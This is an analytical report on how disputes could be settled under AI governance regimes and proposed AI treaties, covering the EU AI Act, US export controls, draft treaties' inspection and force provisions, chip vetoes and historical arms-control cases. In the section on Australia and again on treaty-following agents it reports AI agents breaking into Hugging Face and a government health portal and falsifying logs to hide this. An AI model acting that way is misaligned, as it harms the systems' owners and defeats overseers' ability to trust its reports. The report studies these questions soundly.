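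The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and can include refusing information or access. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This appeal is important because the Commission investigates the breach, decides the case and sets the fine. The Act gave the Commission these enforcement powers from August 2026.

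This procedure affects individual firms, but the rules are general, so a French developer has the same duties as an American or Chinese one if it offers the same kind of model in the EU. Although the Act is symmetric, it will probably affect American firms most because they are the majority of the largest providers. The US government has no formal role in a case against an American company, but it can respond in other ways. In September 2025, Trump threatened trade measures after the Commission fined Google under competition law. A dispute with one firm can therefore become a dispute between governments, with no agreed procedure for handling it.

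The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it generally doesn't cover a model that a company keeps off the EU market. It would be of little use against state B's secret training run if B never offered the finished model there.

### Voluntary promises and blacklists

The United States has taken a softer approach to its own developers. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It provides no legal penalty if an auditor finds that a company has broken its promises.

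The American government is much harsher to some foreign firms. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and often refuses these licences. In January 2025 it added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, saying the firm had helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the charge and kept releasing models.

Officials from several departments decide who goes on the list. They need "reasonable cause" to believe that an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. They don't have to show that it broke a law, or hear its side first. They can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. The default therefore works like snapback against Iran, because a disagreement leaves the penalty in place.

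| | EU AI Act | White House accord | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU | Six American companies | Organisations that US officials name |
| What is the main penalty? | A fine or restrictions on the model | None in law | Loss of access to American technology |
| When can the company reply? | Before a fine | No formal procedure | After the listing, by asking for removal |
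| Who can reverse a penalty? | The EU's Court of Justice | There is none to reverse | The officials who run the list |

The EU procedure and the Entity List can both badly damage a single company. But under the AI Act, the company is accused of breaking a rule that its competitors must also follow, and it can compare its treatment with theirs. A company on the Entity List has no such rule to cite. This lets the US government act quickly and on secret intelligence, but makes it hard for a company to know what would get it removed from the list.

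The United States also restricts AI chip exports to whole countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, anyone shipping these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now needs a licence, except companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian data centre can therefore lose access without being accused of wrongdoing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

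In December 2022 China used a symmetric procedure, a complaint to the World Trade Organization, to challenge earlier American chip restrictions. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge. Even a ruling in China's favour could have had little effect, because the losing side can prevent a final decision by appealing to a body that has had no judges since 2020.

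### What could Australia have done?

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Both companies are American, so they could deal with the matter under American law. According to VOA, Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to its Medicare insurance system. This breach raised a different question because the injured party was a foreign government.

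Australia couldn't rely on the Council of Europe convention, which isn't in force. Australia took part in the negotiations but hasn't signed, and the United States hasn't ratified. If both had been parties to a treaty in force, Australia could have argued that a breach of health data interferes with the right to privacy, which might have overcome the exception for research. But Article 29 would have given Australia only a right to seek negotiations, which it could already do without a treaty.

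Australia also could not use the US–China channel, which is open only to those two countries. If the portal had been Chinese, the United States could have sent a warning through the channel once it was running. The warning might have calmed the Chinese government, but it would not have settled who was responsible or who should pay for repairs.

The European Commission might have had grounds to question OpenAI if the agent used a model available in the EU. The provider of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the Commission, and an attack in Australia might reveal a flaw that also threatens Europeans. But Australia would have supplied information rather than brought a complaint, and any fine would have gone to the EU. The White House accord gives foreign governments no formal way to complain.

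Older international law is a little more useful to Australia. Both countries belong to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, so their police can ask each other for evidence. That convention covers people who break into computers intentionally, and it isn't obvious who, if anyone, at OpenAI intended this breach. The convention's disputes clause is very similar to Article 29, but it also mentions binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options if both sides agree.

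Australia could also claim that the United States itself was responsible. A state generally isn't responsible for a private company's actions unless it directed them or failed to take reasonable steps against a danger it knew about. If the breach came after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia could argue that the United States had been warned. But the International Court of Justice could hear the claim only with US consent, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

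That leaves Australia's own law and its commercial influence. Its regulators could investigate OpenAI, and the government could demand records or compensation as a condition of the company keeping its public contracts. This might well work, because OpenAI presumably wants to keep doing business in Australia. A poorer country with few paying customers would have much less leverage, and no current AI agreement would give it another way to get an answer.

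## Dispute procedures in proposed AI treaties

Several researchers have designed AI treaties that would give a government that suspects a violation or has been harmed more recourse than Australia has today. The most detailed is the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and sets out a complete dispute procedure, which starts with a letter of complaint and can end in military strikes.

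The rules on complaints are symmetric, since any party can accuse any other and the same deadlines apply to all of them. But an Executive Council approves inspections, makes findings and chooses penalties, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either can block any of these decisions, so only those two parties can protect themselves from a finding.

### Complaints and inspections

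Under Article XI, a party that suspects another must notify that party, the Council and the head of the treaty's technical body. The suspected party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they acknowledge that even five days may be too long.

Five days is too long for a big cluster, because the 10,000-chip data centre described earlier would pass this draft's limit in under three. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take about a month, which leaves time for a complaint. The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility, and 16 chips would take about five years to reach the limit. The deadlines therefore suit small violations better than large ones, although a large hidden cluster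 is easier to find before it starts running.

A complainant that isn't satisfied with the explanation can take the matter to the Council, which can commission technical reports and hold closed sessions. Article X also lets the complainant request a challenge inspection without waiting out the five days. Once the Council approves, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This might stop someone from driving away with the chips, but they could still send a trained model out over the internet.

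The inspected state has some protection, because both it and the complainant must approve the inspectors and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The inspected state could stall by rejecting every proposed inspector, so the technical body would keep lists of inspectors the parties had already approved. Twenty visits would probably cover every suspicious building in a small country, but a much smaller share of those in the United States.

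Under the draft, parties also may not punish whistleblowers, such as the engineer in the earlier example, and must offer them asylum. A government that mistreats a whistleblower commits a separate violation, for which the Council can impose the same penalties as for a secret training run.

Access to evidence is less equal. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it collects, unfiltered, while a complainant outside the Council gets only what the Council considers appropriate. This limit matters most for a country without its own satellites.

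If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision and provides no appeal.

The draft allows a quicker response to gaps in the rules. For example, a company might split one large training run into three, each just under the limit. The head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The US–Soviet commissions had no similar procedure, so their dispute over the SS-19 missile lasted until the next treaty.

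### The same accusation against three states

Suppose state A, which has no seat on the Council, has satellite images of an undeclared data centre and an engineer's tip that somebody there is training a model beyond the limit. How the dispute proceeds depends on who owns the data centre.

A small state accused of a violation has no vote. If Washington and Beijing both find the evidence convincing, inspectors could arrive within days, and the Council could then order the state to give up its chips. But because both governments have to agree, either one can end the case against an ally by refusing, much as Russia protected Syria on the UN Security Council.

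If the data centre belongs to China, China must answer A's complaint on the same timetable, but it then votes on whether the data centre may be inspected. Article III requires consensus for every "proactive" decision, and without consensus nothing changes. China can therefore block the inspection, the finding and the penalty, and it can also veto the technical body's decisions. Excluding both parties to the dispute from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would leave the United States as the only judge of China, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

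If the data centre belongs to an American company, the formal outcome is the same, because the US government has the same veto. In practice A might do slightly better. The US government may not know about the run, and Article IV obliges any government that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it. If embarrassed by the discovery, the US government could stop the run itself while still refusing to admit foreign inspectors. China has the same duty, but without inspections A would find it harder to learn whether either government had carried it out.

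Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the treaty's principles and inspections without becoming a party, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then face inspections approved by a Council that includes China, but it would have no right to lodge complaints.

Any declared training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Because decisions require consensus, a disagreement between the two powers stops a declared run but prevents inspection of a suspected secret one. This gives a company some reason to hide a run that might not be approved.

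### Force without a finding

Article XII lets a party act even when the Council is deadlocked. A party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions without a finding or anyone's permission. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also explain its action publicly and stop once the threat has gone.

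Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Credible evidence of an unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's could therefore be enough to justify sabotage under the treaty, even if the developer was only trying to build a better chatbot.

In the example, A would therefore have the right to act against China after China had blocked the inspection, but realistically only the United States could do so. A has the same right to sabotage an American data centre as the United States has to sabotage one of A's, but A is much less likely to use it. If a complaint against a nuclear-armed state is blocked, the likely result is either no action or very dangerous action.

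The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise a party that used unnecessary or disproportionate force. This review presumably needs consensus too, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against their own strikes, while a smaller state that acted too hastily would have no veto.

One objection is that explicit rules on the use of force would make it easier to start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. They think explicit rules would deter cheating more effectively and let the parties limit how force is used. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act.

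The first part of this reply is reasonable, since governments do sometimes bomb weapons programmes without a treaty's permission. But no independent body judges whether the limits on force are met, and the hope that states will wait for a ruling depends on a ruling being possible, which it is not when the accused is China or the United States.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many international lawyers reject self-defence against a threat that isn't imminent, and a training run may be months away from harming anyone. States outside the treaty also would not have consented to Article XII.

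There is also a risk of acting on a mistake. Scher and colleagues include among their precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had by then given up most of the weapons at issue. They add that a precedent shows only that something is feasible, not that it works.

They also admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They propose building up to one in stages, starting with voluntary disclosures and secure communication channels. The US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

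### Fifteen members and majority votes

A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The draft's complaint deadlines, penalties and Protective Actions are almost identical to the first version's, but its Council is much larger and decides by majority.

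| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Council? | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| What does an inspection need? | Consensus | A majority |
| What does a finding need? | Consensus | A majority |
| Who approves declared runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations? | American and Chinese inspectors | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
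| Who sees the evidence? | The United States and China see all of it | All parties see enough to judge a violation once the agency has identified one |
| Who can block an amendment? | Any Council member | Any party |

Here the permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto, so A's complaint against China would lead to an inspection if eight of the 15 members voted for one. China could vote against the inspection, but to block it, seven other members would also have to vote no, abstain or stay away. The United States would be in the same position. The text doesn't make clear whether a majority of the members present is enough to find a violation. If it is, six states could find either country in violation at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten.

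The same majority could recommend Protective Actions, so a few governments could call for strikes on a nuclear power, though they couldn't force anyone to carry them out. A finding would still be useful to A, because A could then show other governments more than its own claims.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council on the grounds that power over AI is already concentrated in two countries and neither will join a treaty that doesn't reflect this. They also think that fewer vetoes make the treaty quicker to change, and that other states might join the Council later. But under a consensus rule, every new member brings another veto, so adding Britain, France and Russia would make the Council look more representative but make findings harder to reach.

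Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go ahead unless three-quarters of its Council votes to stop them. This is their most useful feature, and neither version copies it. Scher and colleagues could adapt the rule even for a Council of two by letting an inspection go ahead unless both members objected. China could then block an inspection on its own territory only if the United States also objected. China might accept this in exchange for the same power over inspections in the United States, although both governments would also have to accept complaints from all other parties.

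### Twelve months' notice or four?

A state that dislikes a finding, or fears one, may try to withdraw from the treaty. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows this with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised the state's supreme interests. During that year, the state must hand over all its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. It can still be a target of Protective Actions after it withdraws.

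A small country would lose a great deal by leaving under these terms. But the United States would have to give up or destroy most of the world's AI computing power, and it is hard to imagine an American government doing so because a treaty it was abandoning required it. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to leaving are difficult to enforce, and they mention North Korea. They still favor trying because superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether or not its maker belonged to the treaty.

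Finke imagines a more pessimistic case, an agreement between China and the members of NATO in which no party can halt another's AI development. Parties would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which makes findings more important than they first appear. A cheat's reputation suffers only if other governments believe it cheated, and without an authorised finding, they may side with their allies. A Council on which the respondent has a veto would therefore weaken the main incentive to comply.

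His four-month notice period follows from the same assumption and matches the time in which an outsider could build a large data centre. It is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Scher and colleagues can ask for 12 months because they expect members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary.

Both withdrawal rules have drawbacks. A respondent under Finke's agreement could give notice as soon as it received a complaint and leave before a slow procedure finished. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would have to wait a year to leave even if Protective Actions had failed. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every state capable of developing frontier AI joined. He leaves open what should happen when other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate, the problem that arose over North Korea's withdrawal.

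### Alternatives without a powerful council

Other proposals try not to rely on a council to find a great power guilty. Daley proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on the consequences of a breach. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie consider giving each side some control over the other's chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include chip licences in a system for stopping dangerous training runs. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions. Some legal scholars have suggested AI agents that refuse to break a treaty.

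| Proposal | Who may complain? | Against whom? | Who decides? | What remedy? | What is the default outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting agreement | The United States or China | The other | Not specified | Consequences fixed in advance | Not specified |
| Shared chip control | Any government with a veto | The other side's chip users | Each government for itself | The chips stop | The chips stop or keep running, depending on the design |
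| Licence withdrawal | Regulators or inspectors | A developer or data centre | Whoever issues the licence | The chips stop | The chips stop when the licence expires |
| Jurisdictional certification | Mainly the certifying organisation | A whole jurisdiction | The certifying organisation | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | No trade without a certificate |
| Treaty-following agents | Nobody has to | The agent's own user | The agent, or a body it must obey | The agent refuses | Whatever its developer trained it to do |

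### Consequences agreed in advance

Daley's agreement would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, but it wouldn't limit AI development. A party would break the agreement only by carrying out such a run without declaring it or without letting the other side monitor it. The two countries would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets.

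This would avoid one weakness of the Iran deal, in which the complainant decided whether a problem was serious enough for snapback. Small penalties would also make it easier to respond to a small violation. But the parties could still disagree about whether the facts fit a definition. If American analysts think that three linked runs were really one, and Chinese analysts disagree, Beijing would see the agreed penalty as a breach of the agreement.

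Daley proposes to narrow such disputes before they start. The parties would test the monitoring system against agreed methods of cheating, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel trusted by all parties would handle the secret parts. A government that suddenly demanded more evidence would then have to explain what the tests had missed. He says this would slow but not end the cycle of suspicion and demands for access, and it wouldn't work if the parties didn't trust the panel.

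He doesn't specify what happens if the two governments disagree about a particular case. A jointly run secretariat could find the evidence suspicious and ask for access, but presumably neither government would let it rule against them without having some say. By default, the respondent would therefore probably continue the disputed activity, as in the US–Soviet commissions.

Daley also accepts the objection that a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival about its training runs. His proposal works only if both sides expect the competition to continue and fear surprises more than they value secrecy. He presents it as a way to study the problem, not as a treaty ready for signature, since a real treaty would also have to include other countries that host chips.

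### Control over each other's chips

Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can check what the chip is doing and stop it from running. Governments could use these chips for a mutual veto. In the simplest version, each chip needs a licence to operate, and each bloc of states can switch off much of the other's computing power.

A complainant that could switch off its rival's chips could stop a suspicious run within hours, without an inspection or a finding. This power would also be easy to abuse. A government could use it over a trade dispute, shutting down chips that the rival's hospitals and banks might be using. Scher and colleagues mention an even harsher form, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches that can permanently disable each other's clusters.

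Aarne and Petrie see the veto as leverage that would help a country with weaker AI persuade the leading country to slow down or share its technology. They don't expect governments to use the veto regularly. To limit abuse, they suggest that small clusters and workloads already judged safe should always be allowed to run. They also describe an alternative in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so the chips would stop only if all of those states refused.

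A disagreement turns the chips off under the mutual veto, but leaves them on if one licence is enough. In the second case, China could keep licensing a Chinese data centre that everyone else thought was violating the agreement. The protection against abuse therefore also protects a violator, much like the vetoes on the two-member Council.

A mutual shutdown under the veto would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies own far more of the world's AI computing power than Chinese ones. The United States might demand that each side be able to stop only a fixed amount of computing power, or only new training runs. Aarne and Petrie consider a narrower veto on new kinds of training, but say it would be harder to build.

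The chips could also enforce shared rules automatically, without any state having to complain. Participating states would have to sign each update to the rules, and an update might last for three months. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government that secretly found a way around the restrictions could refuse to sign new rules and leave its rivals bound by the old ones. They think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

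Critics of AI agreements say that someone will always gain by cheating first. Aarne and Petrie reply with a simple model of a race between two powers. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5 times the current balance of power, places no value on losing or on a catastrophe, and has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheats first. Cheating is then worth 1.125 (0.75 × 1.5) multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens, while staying in the agreement is worth 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe is above about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie give.

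The result depends heavily on how much the government values victory. If it values winning at three times the current balance, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed about 56 per cent. The model assumes that both powers take the risk seriously, and it doesn't cover honest disagreements about whether someone has cheated.

Aarne and Petrie tentatively conclude that an agreement relying on verification would be more stable than one with rules built into the chips, because a party that catches another cheating can respond immediately. But they largely leave conventional enforcement out of scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten do the same with disputes between signatories. The chips Aarne and Petrie describe could show that a declaration was false more reliably than satellites could, but governments would still have to agree on how to respond.

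### Licences that authorities can withdraw

A chip licence can also be aimed at a single company. Al Ramiah and colleagues include licences in their Compute Pause Button, a set of controls for stopping training runs above an agreed size. Chips without permission could not carry out such a run, and regulators could seize illegal chips or fine a data centre that got around the rules.

Withdrawing a licence would have the same advantage as the small penalties in the North American labour procedure, but who issues the licence matters a great deal. If the Chinese government licenses Chinese chips, an American complaint can succeed only when Beijing agrees to punish a Chinese company. Scher and colleagues suggest that each chip's continued operation could require approval from several countries. This would let foreign governments act directly against the company, but they could also abuse that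 power.

Licences could also settle some disputes without anyone proving guilt. Suppose 500 chips disappear from a country's records. Its government says thieves took them, but a rival suspects they are in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the government could show good faith by letting everyone see that the missing chips no longer receive licences. The chips would then soon stop working, even if they were in a secret data centre.

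All this requires suitable hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technical controls aren't ready for use, and millions of existing chips have no such lock. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could avoid a new restriction on an existing chip by refusing to install the update. Inspectors would still have to find the chips, so the dispute over who may order an inspection would remain.

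Al Ramiah and colleagues divide their system into setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance. They compare this with taxation, where an audit may lead to a penalty. But taxpayers can usually contest an audit, and a company that loses its licence would want the same right. An independent panel could hear its case while the licence was suspended for a few days.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

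Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify a country's system for supervising civilian AI, instead of inspecting each company. Member states could then ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The idea comes from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each country oversees its airlines.

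This avoids some difficult disputes. If a company broke the rules, the organisation could ask whether the company's government had adequate rules and had enforced them, without having to prove that the government had ordered the violation. A country might also find it less humiliating to be told that its regulator needs more staff than to be accused of cheating on a treaty.

The default also favours compliance, because a country must be certified before it can trade. But the penalty works only if other countries are willing to give up that trade. They could probably shut out a small exporter easily. Refusing American AI products would be expensive for almost everyone, and some governments might ignore the organisation's decision. The procedure would then be symmetric in form but mostly affect suppliers that other countries could do without.

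An audit would also be too slow and too general to resolve a dispute over the secret run in the example. It could find that state B supervised its companies badly, but it might take months and might never show whether a particular model exceeded the threshold. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, B could also try to avoid an audit by saying that the data centre was military.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

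The last idea is to build the rules into the AI systems. A treaty-following agent would generally do what its user asked but refuse any action that violated an agreed treaty. If B's officials told it to organise an undeclared training run, it would decline. Ideally, this would prevent the violation, so there would be nothing to dispute.

The agent would still have to decide what the treaty meant. It could recognise a single run above 10^25 operations, but it might not know whether to add up three smaller runs that produced one model. The parties could disagree about this in good faith, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about heavy missiles. If each country trained its own agents, American agents might learn the American interpretation and Chinese agents the Chinese one, and each side would accuse the other of building agents that broke the treaty.

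The parties could authorise a joint body to interpret the treaty and require every agent to follow its rulings. This would help with questions of law if the body could decide without unanimous consent. If either power could veto an interpretation, an agent would have to either refuse whenever the meaning was disputed or carry on until told to stop. The parties would need to choose between these defaults before anyone deployed the agents. Refusing might let a rival halt useful work by inventing a dispute, while carrying on would favour whichever government interpreted its own obligations more leniently.

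Reliability is a more basic problem. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict with any certainty how a current AI system will act in situations that differ from its training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also falsified logs, so inspectors couldn't accept an agent's account of its conduct without checking it. Even a perfectly obedient agent would be a limited safeguard if B could switch to another model or give the job to human engineers.

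## How the designs compare on settlement, compliance and joining

Neither design did best on all three outcomes in the six main cases compared in the table below. The US–Soviet commissions and the Chemical Weapons Convention were symmetric, and the procedures for Iraq and for Mexican workplaces were target-specific. Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal mixed the two designs. The table omits the proposed AI treaties because nobody has tried them.

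| | US–Soviet commissions | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards (North Korea) | Iraq after 1991 | Iran deal | USMCA labour procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Either side | Any party | International inspectors | UN inspectors | Any participant | Either government |
| Against whom? | The other side | Any party | States without nuclear weapons | Iraq | Iran or another participant | One workplace, in practice in Mexico |
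| Who decides? | Both sides, by agreement | The members, by large majorities | The IAEA's Board, then the Security Council | The Security Council | The complainant | An independent panel |
| What remedy? | Whatever both accept, or withdrawal | Loss of votes and other rights | Loss of technical aid, then possible sanctions | An embargo on exports | UN sanctions, on Iran only | Tariffs or bans on the site's goods |
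| What is the default outcome? | The disputed activity continues | A challenge inspection goes ahead, but a penalty doesn't | Doubt can count against the state, but sanctions need a vote | The embargo stays | The sanctions return | If the governments disagree, the panel rules |
| Did disputes get settled? | Often in the 1970s, less often later | Not while Assad ruled Syria | No | No, war followed | No | Mostly |
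| Did the parties comply? | Partly | Syria didn't until Assad fell | Only in part, under a separate deal | Iraq largely did, after years of obstruction | Iran did until 2019, but the US left in 2018 | Many workplaces fixed the problem |
| Did states join and stay? | Both joined, and the US later left two treaties | Yes, though Syria joined under threat | North Korea joined and then left | Iraq had no choice | Iran joined for sanctions relief | Mexico joined for market access and stayed |

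### Settlement

Parties settled small disputes under both designs. The United States shrank and later removed its Minuteman shelters under a symmetric procedure, and Mexican employers reran votes or paid dismissed workers under a target-specific one. These respondents could fix the problem without giving up much. The Soviet Union had far more to lose by giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar, as did Iran with its enrichment programme, and those disputes went on for years. How much the respondent has to give up therefore probably matters more for settlement than whether the procedure treats everyone alike.

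Many settlements also happen outside the formal procedure. *Friendship and Trade Agreements*, a draft paper by Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal (2025), notes that states settle very few trade disputes through the procedures in their preferential trade agreements. *The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman 2002) reports that 35 to 40 per cent of World Trade Organization cases ended before they reached a panel. Guzman concludes that governments still bargain when there is a tribunal, but the side that expects to lose will settle for less.

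Guzman also thinks a tribunal can make a concession easier to defend at home. Voters may see a negotiated settlement as surrender, but a government that loses a case can say it had no choice. The US–Soviet commissions helped governments save face by keeping the whole discussion private. An AI agreement could combine the two approaches, with private consultation first and a public ruling only if consultation fails.

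The commissions had no outside investigators, which is normal for agreements between two states. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In the two-party agreements, the parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more than two parties, international bodies ran nearly half. These bodies ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 used for challenge verification.

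Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states are adversaries. They may be right, because a state has less reason to trust an inspection by its accuser. But a simpler explanation for their figures is that agreements with many members tend to have both international inspectors and challenge inspections. The figures also describe treaty provisions, which governments may never use.

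The analysis comes from an online event in April 2026 where more than 20 teams spent two days exploring arms control data, according to *AMC Data*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The teams' outputs are short and exploratory, and their counts sometimes differ. For example, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, find the same 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties instead of 31.

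Disputes about what a rule means are harder to settle by consultation. Of the bodies in the table, only the USMCA panels were independent and ruled on such questions. States seem to expect this problem. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of more than 140 agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the less precise ones were more likely to send disputes to an outside body. She also found that states delegated about as much, with no clear difference, when a superpower was among the signatories. This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, but most of her sample covers subjects such as investment or pollution, where a superpower can tolerate losing a case.

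### Compliance

Target-specific procedures generally won more concessions from their targets. Iraq gave up its banned weapons and Iran accepted severe limits for more than three years, whereas the commissions struggled for six years over one radar. But the Iraqi and Iranian procedures were backed by large economic penalties, and neither did anything to make the complainants keep their own promises.

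A party can also face more pressure to comply than an agreement's text shows. Koremenos (2014) argues that an agreement without incentives to comply can still be meaningful, because enforcement can come from outside it, as when the United States linked START to the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Most treaties do not include binding dispute procedures, even though such procedures may improve compliance. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman examined 100 treaties and found that only 20 required the parties to accept a ruling by a neutral third party. Twelve of those 20 protected foreign investment. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, Koremenos (2007) found dispute clauses in about half of her sample. Her share is higher mainly because she counts any dispute provision, including a promise to negotiate.

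According to Guzman, a state that a tribunal rules against loses some of its reputation, which makes other governments less willing to sign agreements with it. The injured state gains almost nothing from this loss, so the two states together are worse off than if there had been no ruling. They therefore accept a dispute resolution clause only if it prevents enough violations to make up for that risk.

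He therefore expects binding clauses mainly where the stakes are low, many states take part, the parties are about equally likely to break the rules, and the tribunal rarely makes mistakes. When the stakes are very high, the loss of reputation is too small to change a government's decision, so the clause only adds a further loss to violations that would have happened anyway. A US–China agreement on advanced AI would have very high stakes and only two members, so it is close to the worst case in his theory.

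He suggests using remedies that compensate the injured party, since one side then gains what the other loses. Shutting down a violator's data centre compensates the injured party only by slowing a rival. Transferring some of the violator's chips to the complainant would compensate it directly, but would also give it a reason to exaggerate its claim.

Security agreements seem to avoid penalties. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's later book, almost half of economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, compared with a much smaller share of security agreements. An international organisation is involved in monitoring in 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, which suggests that states are more willing to let outsiders monitor them than punish them.

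*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another Uppsala team, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights the team chose itself. START came first with 59, followed by New START with 57, the INF Treaty with 54 and the Iran deal with 49. The team credits this to "political symmetry", since the United States and the Soviet Union could demand the same access from each other.

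That fits the first three treaties but not the fourth, because the inspections under the Iran deal were all in Iran. Strong verification seems possible either when two rivals open up to each other or when one state is under enough pressure to open up alone. It doesn't guarantee compliance. The INF Treaty scored third, but its inspections had ended long before the dispute over the 9M729.

### Joining

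Every target in these cases was coerced or offered something in return, and no great power accepted a procedure that could penalise it alone.

One-sided terms are still fairly common. Of the 25 security agreements in Koremenos's 2009 paper, 68 per cent were symmetric, 28 per cent gave members unequal procedural rights, for example in voting or monitoring, and one (4 per cent) had unequal goals. She worked from the treaty texts, so she would have counted an agreement as symmetric if it was symmetric in form but unequal in effect. The true share of unequal agreements is therefore probably higher.

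Guzman's theory helps explain why targets need something in return. A state that expects to be the injured party about as often as the violator can accept a tribunal, because it gains from some rulings and loses from others. But a state that expects to be the respondent nearly every time will want compensation before it signs. Guzman adds that such payments are hard to arrange between governments, so some agreements that would benefit both sides never happen.

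Evidence from environmental treaties suggests that compensation can greatly increase participation. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined 211 treaties that were open to every country. Treaties with a dispute procedure attracted about 29 per cent more ratifications than similar treaties without one, while those with specific targets attracted about 30 per cent fewer. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference. Help for developing countries had by far the largest association: treaties that offered it attracted more than seven times as many ratifications.

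Aid may not have caused all the extra ratifications, because governments are more likely to include it when they want nearly every country to join. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the enforcement clauses may have been too weak to deter any country from joining. A clause that could bring back UN sanctions might well have a different effect.

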